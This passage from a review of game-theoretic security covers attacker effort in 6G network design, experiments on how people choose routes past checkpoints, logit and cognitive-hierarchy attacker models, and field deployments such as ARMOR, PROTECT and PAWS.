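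These experiments measure how close the fast programs come to exact answers. They don't show how much the defender gained from random monitoring on the same graphs. A planner would need that figure to decide whether a random schedule is worth the trouble. The tests would also be hard to repeat, because the report omits how the payoffs, entry points and targets were chosen.

### When the attacker chooses his effort

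The intruders described so far choose only where to go. In *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (Varshney and Wu, 2026), the intruder also decides how hard to try. The paper is about the design of 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Governments want 6G to have open interfaces, so that equipment from different makers works together. Each open interface is a new way in for an intruder and a new place for the defender to monitor.

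The defender decides which interfaces to open and how much to spend on *hardening*, which makes an attack step less likely to work, and on monitoring, which makes it more likely that she notices it. The *yield* Θ of a route is the value of its target multiplied by the chance of completing each step undetected. With effort *a*, the attacker gains *a* × Θ and pays *c* × *a*²/2. His best effort is Θ/*c*, so the defender's expected loss is

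*a* × Θ = Θ²/*c*.

With *c* = 1 and a yield of 2, the attacker's effort is 2 and the defender's loss is 4. If the defender halves the yield, the attacker also halves his effort, and her loss falls to 1. In a model with fixed effort, the loss would fall only to 2, which would undervalue the protection.

Varshney and Wu applied this to a simplified network with 15 functions and eight interfaces that the defender could open. They worked out the best protection for all 256 combinations. In the table, the total cost is 0.4 times the loss from attacks plus the cost of interfaces and protection:

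| Design | Separate modules | Loss from attacks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open interfaces | 1 | 2.10 | 1.06 |
| Four open interfaces | 6 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Fully open | 15 | 0.97 | 1.14 |

The four open interfaces are worthwhile only with protection. Without any hardening or monitoring, they raise the loss by 31.3%, from 12.53 for an equally unprotected closed design to 16.46. An AI monitor also adds risk, though less, because an intruder can attack it too. If installing the monitor makes an attack step 16% more likely to succeed, it must stop at least 14% of the attacks that pass there to offset the added risk.

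Varshney and Wu chose the numbers to give plausible behaviour and did not estimate them from real incidents. They tested how much the result depends on some of these numbers, and found that the closed design is best if open interfaces add two and a half times as much exposure as assumed and detectors are no better than assumed.

The best design also depends on the assumption about effort. In the basic model, doubling the effort always doubles the gain. Another version puts a ceiling on useful effort, as when an attacker has limited people or time. In that version, the closed design was best until the ceiling reached about seven times the attacker's effort in the basic model, and the design with six modules was best only from about ten times upward.

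## How people attack, and what field use shows

In most of the tests so far, the attacker is a program that knows the defender's odds and looks for the best route. A real smuggler may misjudge the risk, follow a habit or take the road that looks quietest. In a zero-sum game, a defender who has planned for a perfect attacker gains whatever he loses by choosing badly. In other games, his mistakes can hurt her. In either case, she might do better if she knew how people choose.

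### Choosing a route past one checkpoint

*Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, 2014) turned the attacker's problem into an online game, with players from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each player saw a small network, the probability of a checkpoint on every edge, and the points at stake, and then picked a route to a target. The defender had one checkpoint, so the risk of a route was the sum of the probabilities along it. Players received 50 cents for taking part and one cent per point, which added $1.10 on average. They learned their results only after the last round, so they could not adjust their play based on earlier results.

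The first experiment used three networks with one target each. Yang combined them with different checkpoint odds to make 40 games, and 40 people played each game. To describe their choices, Yang used *quantal response*, a model in which people choose better options more often but do not always choose the best one. The probability that the attacker takes route *i* is

exp(λ × *U*ᵢ) / Σ exp(λ × *U*ₖ), summed over all routes *k*,

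where *U*ᵢ is his expected payoff on route *i*. If λ is 0, he picks every route equally often. As λ grows, he comes closer to always picking the best one. A λ of 0.34 fitted the players' choices best.

In the example with two roads to a target worth 10, police guard the north road 70% of the time and the south road 30%, so the attacker expects 3 in the north and 7 in the south. With λ = 0.34, the two exponentials are exp(0.34 × 3) = 2.8 and exp(0.34 × 7) = 10.8. He therefore goes south with probability 10.8/13.6, or about 80%, whereas a perfectly rational attacker would always go south.

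The difference matters in the game with the warehouse and the hospital, where the attacker values both at 10 but the police lose 1 at the warehouse and 10 at the hospital. The police commit to guarding the hospital road for some share of the time:

| Share of time on the hospital road | Police loss, perfectly rational attacker | Police loss, attacker with λ = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.51 | 2.63 |
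| 60% | 0.60 | 1.74 |
| 87% | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Guarding the hospital road 51% of the time is enough to send a perfectly rational attacker to the warehouse. An attacker with λ = 0.34 hardly distinguishes an expected payoff of 5.1 from one of 4.9, so he goes to the hospital almost half the time. The best plan against him guards the hospital road about 87% of the time. Compared with the 51% plan, it lowers the police's expected loss by 1.73 against this attacker but raises it by 0.36 against a perfectly rational one.

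Planning for an imperfectly rational attacker gains less in a zero-sum game. When the north road leads to a target worth 10 and the south road to one worth 20, the equilibrium plan guards the north road a third of the time and limits the expected loss to 6.67. Against an attacker with λ = 0.34, the police do best to guard the north road 30% of the time, but this lowers the loss only to 6.58. If the attacker is perfectly rational, the same plan raises the loss to 7.

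In the second experiment, Yang tested such plans on people, using eight networks, four with one target and four with several, and two sets of payoffs for each. For each of the 16 games, none of them zero-sum, Yang computed eight plans, and 40 people played against each plan. One plan covered all edges equally. Of the others, one was built for an attacker who always takes the worst route for the defender, one for a perfectly rational attacker, one for an attacker who follows quantal response, and four for people who use rules of thumb.

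On average, the quantal response plan did better than the first three plans, with one target and with several. The plan for a perfectly rational attacker came close to it on networks with one target but fell well behind on networks with several. Yang's explanation is that expected payoffs become harder to work out with more targets and routes. The results are averages, with no tests of whether chance could explain the differences, so they are better evidence of which plan is better than of how much better it is.

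### Rules of thumb

Yang also tried to find out what players look at when they do not work out the expected payoff. The candidates were the number of edges on the route and the highest, lowest, average and total coverage of its edges. Yang fitted each rule to half of the games and used it to predict the other half. The best single predictor was the highest coverage of any edge on the route, which beat the expected payoff. (The thesis swaps the formulas for highest and lowest coverage in one table, but its text consistently names the highest.)

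A player who judges each route only by its most dangerous edge can choose a bad route. Suppose two routes lead to a target worth 10. One has three edges, each with a checkpoint 10% of the time, and the other has a single edge with a checkpoint 20% of the time. Because there is only one checkpoint, the total risk is 30% on the first route and 20% on the second. A perfectly rational attacker takes the second route, and quantal response with λ = 0.34 predicts that 58% of people do so. The worst-edge rule, with the weight Yang estimated, predicts that 73% take the first route, which is riskier.

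All four plans based on rules of thumb did better than the quantal response plan on networks with several targets. Oddly, none did better on networks with one target, the only kind to which Yang had fitted the rules. The rule that best predicted the players' choices in the second experiment combined the highest and the total coverage, but on networks with one target, all but one of the other plans gave the defender a better result than the plan based on this rule.

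In *Beware the Soothsayer*, Ford, Nguyen and colleagues studied this mismatch between prediction and protection in a larger experiment, with several checkpoints and zero-sum payoffs. Of the 551 people who signed up, 394 finished all the rounds and avoided the routes that were certain to lead to capture. Each person played on 15 networks with two entry points, at most 30 edges, and three targets worth 3, 5 and 8 points. Players who were caught scored nothing. Players earned $1.50 plus a cent per point.

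On average, 70% of attacks on a network used only three of its routes. The researchers fitted quantal response and three variants of it. All three variants gave separate weights to risk and reward, and two also weighted features such as the length of the route. The researchers then computed a plan from each fitted model and tested it on new players.

An experiment on several networks tested, for each network, whether the models that predicted attacks better also produced plans that protected the defender better. The relationship was strong in only 22% to 24% of comparisons, depending on how prediction error was measured. In an earlier experiment, where people chose among 24 targets and did not travel, the better predictor also had the better plan in 85% to 91% of comparisons. That figure is less impressive than it looks because the earlier experiment compared only two models, so chance alone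 would have given 50%. The network experiment compared more models, which made a strong correlation harder to get by chance.

The results depended on the data used to fit the models. A cautious plan that guards against the worst case tends to make all routes to the same target equally risky, so a player's choice among those routes does not show how much risk matters to them. On 11 of the 15 networks, the cautious plan offered only three distinct combinations of risk and reward, one for each target. Over all the networks it offered 50, while another plan offered 86. When models were fitted to data from that second plan, better prediction went with better protection about twice as often.

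Ford and colleagues used similar numbers of players for both sets of data, so sample size doesn't explain the improvement. But with only two sets, they could not rule out that some other difference between them caused it. The finding implies that police may learn least about how attackers choose from the plan that protects best today.

### Experts

People who play for cents may not behave like trained attackers, so Yang also describes games with 27 serving or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They chose among eight targets and did not have to plan a route. In all 22 sets of payoffs, the defense plan designed for a perfectly rational attacker did worse than one based on a version of quantal response, and the difference was statistically significant in 19.

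The experts played better than the online workers, with a fitted λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. (λ depends on the size of the payoffs, so these values should not be compared with the 0.34 from the network games.) Modelling the attacker also gave less of an advantage against the experts. The plan based on quantal response and a rival plan, MATCH, each did better in 11 of the 22 cases. MATCH does not predict the attacker's choice, but limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker departs from his best option. Yang had fitted the model to online workers, and one fitted to experts might have done better.

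Both groups saw the exact probabilities on the screen. A real attacker has to estimate them from observation, and risks prison or death if he is wrong. The experiments are good evidence that people make mistakes even when they know the odds, but they give little indication of how large the mistakes would be in a real attack.

### A logit rule for whole routes

The denominator of the quantal response formula is a sum over all routes, and Yang's networks were small enough to list them. Mai, Bose and colleagues, in *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary*, remove this limit on size for a somewhat different game. The defender gives each of a set of *critical* vertices a coverage probability, within a limit for each type of guard. The attacker travels from a fixed start to a fixed destination and collects a payoff at every vertex on the way, which is lower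 where coverage is higher. Meeting a guard does not end his journey, so he can attack several vertices on one trip. Payoffs add up along the route, so coverage probabilities are enough to compute them.

A route with total payoff *U* has a probability proportional to exp(*U*/μ), which is quantal response with μ = 1/λ. This *logit rule* for whole routes is equivalent to a series of random choices, one at each vertex, and the sum over routes can be built up backwards from the destination. Let *Z* be 1 at the destination. At every other vertex,

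*Z*(*s*) = exp(*v*(*s*)/μ) × (the sum of *Z* over the vertices that can come next),

where *v*(*s*) is the payoff at vertex *s*.

Suppose the attacker first chooses between A, with payoff −1, and B, with payoff −2, and then between C, with payoff −1, and D, with payoff 0. With μ = 1, *Z* is 0.368 at C and 1 at D, which add up to 1.368. *Z* is then exp(−1) × 1.368 = 0.503 at A and exp(−2) × 1.368 = 0.185 at B, so it is 0.688 at the start. The attacker goes to A with probability 0.503/0.688, or 73%. Listing the four routes gives the same total of 0.688. With 20 such choices in a row, there would be over a million routes, but the method would need only about 40 short calculations.

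The same kind of recursion computes how the defender's result changes when she adds a little coverage at any vertex. The algorithm DynP uses this to shift coverage step by step in the direction that most improves her result. It can get stuck at a peak that isn't the highest, because her result may have several. In a 2023 version of the paper, Mai and colleagues proved that finding the best plan is NP-hard when the attacker is perfectly rational (μ = 0).

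To get a guarantee, they solve a *restricted problem*, which counts only the routes that pass exactly one critical vertex. The 2023 version describes this problem as convex and the published version as unimodal. In either case, the step-by-step method has no lower peak to get stuck on and can find the best plan. How good this plan is in the full game depends on two ratios, β₁ and β₂. They compare the total weight, exp(*U*/μ), of the routes that pass several critical vertices with that of the routes that pass only one. If the restricted problem is solved exactly, the defender's result is at least

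*F* / ((1 + β₁)(1 + β₂)) − κ × (β₁ + β₂ + β₁β₂) / ((1 + β₁)(1 + β₂)),

where *F* is the best possible result and κ is the largest total that the defender's payoffs at all critical vertices, taken without their signs, can reach.

If both ratios are 0.01, the bound is 0.98 × *F* − 0.02 × κ. The bound weakens as κ grows, and κ grows with the number of critical vertices. With 50 of them, each worth up to 1 to the defender, κ is 50. The defender gets at most about 1 from an attacker who nearly always passes only one of them, so the bound is about zero and guarantees her nothing. The restricted problem also leaves out routes that avoid every critical vertex, so the bound makes sense only if no such route exists. It suits a network with a few important vertices that are far apart.

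Mai and colleagues tested random networks of 20 to 100 vertices, with 80% of the vertices critical and an edge between most pairs, so a typical route could pass many critical vertices. They compared DynP with two methods that sample routes, LiSD and a simpler baseline. LiSD samples 90 routes, approximates the exponential function by straight segments and solves an integer program. It found the best plan most often, in 45% to 65% of the 20 networks of each size, compared with 0% to 35% for DynP.

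The differences between the methods were often small. On networks of 100 vertices, the average improvement over the worst method was 93% for LiSD, 89% for DynP and 88% for the baseline. The tests show that sampling is competitive with the exact recursion. They do not test the restricted problem's guarantee, and the logit rule and μ = 2 were assumed without data from people.

### Thinking a few steps ahead

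Quantal response describes attackers who know the odds but choose imprecisely, while *cognitive hierarchy* theory describes people who reason precisely but underestimate how far ahead others think. DuBois, Peper and Albert (2023), in *Interdicting attack plans with boundedly-rational players and multiple attackers*, apply cognitive hierarchy theory to an organisation that chooses security measures for its computer system. The measures are fixed, and attackers do not see them. A level 0 attacker ignores defences and takes the most promising next step each time, and a level 0 defender does nothing. At higher levels, each attacker plans against a defender one level lower, and each defender plans against a mixture of attackers from all lower levels.

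In the paper's example, an attacker who wants to steal a server succeeds with probability 0.09 on a left path and 0.102 on a right path. The defender can afford one of three measures. Against level 0 attackers, who go right, she chooses the measure that cuts the right path to 0.074. A level 2 attacker expects this and goes left. The level 3 defender, who expects two attackers on the right and one on the left, chooses a measure that helps on both paths. The level 4 defender protects the left path. (The table in the paper sends the level 3 attacker right, although he expects the measure on the right path and would do better on the left. The defender's choice at level 4 assumes that he goes left.)

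DuBois and colleagues generated 100 random networks with five layers of five vertices, where the defender could buy four of ten measures. On average, defenders at higher levels stopped more attacks. But in the one network they examined closely, attackers at levels 5 to 9 did best against defenders at levels 7 and 8. Attackers were more successful when the defender misjudged their level, and underestimating it was slightly worse than overestimating it.

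That last result gives a planner some reason to prepare for clever attackers, but the simulated attackers were built to follow the theory. The study measures what a defender loses by misjudging such attackers, and provides no evidence that real intruders think this way. The paper cites findings that most people do not think beyond level 2 or 3, so much of the range it simulates, up to level 10, may not describe real attackers.

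### Airport, harbour and park

The systems that security agencies have used do not include the route game of the Mumbai model. ARMOR, which schedules road checkpoints and terminal dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, models the attacker as choosing one road or terminal from a list. Pita and colleagues compared its schedules with uniformly random ones inside their model and collected the opinions of the airport police, but neither measures whether ARMOR has prevented an attack. Attacks on an airport are so rare that a year without one is very little evidence of whether the program works. Most early systems of this kind also assumed a perfectly rational attacker, as Yang noted in *Designing Better Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games*.

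PROTECT, which schedules US Coast Guard patrols, does not assume that attackers are perfectly rational. It uses quantal response to predict which target an attacker will choose. The Coast Guard began using it in the port of Boston in 2011 (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012). The patrol boats follow routes between areas of the harbour, but the attacker in the model has no route and appears at a target. The researchers compared the new schedules with earlier ones drawn up by people, and a team of mock attackers judged the new patrols a better deterrent. This is useful evidence of how the patrols look to someone planning an attack, but the team did not try to get past them.

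PAWS plans ranger patrols against poachers. In its model, poachers choose an area of a park in which to set snares, and only the rangers have routes. Yang designed an early version for Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, based the simulated poachers' preferences on the choices of 760 experimental subjects, and tested the plans by simulation on 64 square kilometres of the park. In *Deploying PAWS*, Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2016) report that rangers using PAWS in a Malaysian forest found more signs of people and animals per kilometre than earlier patrols had. This suggests that PAWS sent the rangers to better places, but it does not show that poaching fell. The earlier patrols also took place at other times, so conditions may have differed.

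Poaching and fare evasion are easier to study than terrorism because they happen often. *Game-theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) describes the closest thing to a controlled field test of inspections along a route, which took place on trains in Los Angeles. Ticket inspectors caught more passengers without tickets when they followed schedules computed from a game than when they followed random schedules that officers could adjust. The number caught directly measures an inspection's yield, but a good deterrent would eventually lower that number.

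Passengers in the Los Angeles model take a known trip and decide only whether to pay. They cannot take a detour to avoid an inspector, so the trial did not test how well a plan anticipates detours. Correa and colleagues did model detours, but they compared their plans only by computation.

The same is true of the other route games. Jain and colleagues said that RUGGED needed more work before the police in Mumbai could use it. The later papers on SNARES, MiCANS and TSO, the Sandia study of radiation sensors, and the study of checkpoints on the border between the United States and Mexico report tests on computers only. Smuggling would suit a trial, since traffickers keep coming and can change their routes. Wang, Mate and colleagues (2019) model smuggling with a boundedly rational attacker in *Using Graph Convolutional Networks to Learn Interdiction Games*. They write that inspections at checkpoints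 have had quite limited effect because governments have few staff to cover vast areas. A trial could alternate weekly between a computed plan and the usual one. Researchers would have to measure smuggling on roads without checkpoints as well as seizures at the checkpoints, because seizure figures miss traffickers who take another road.
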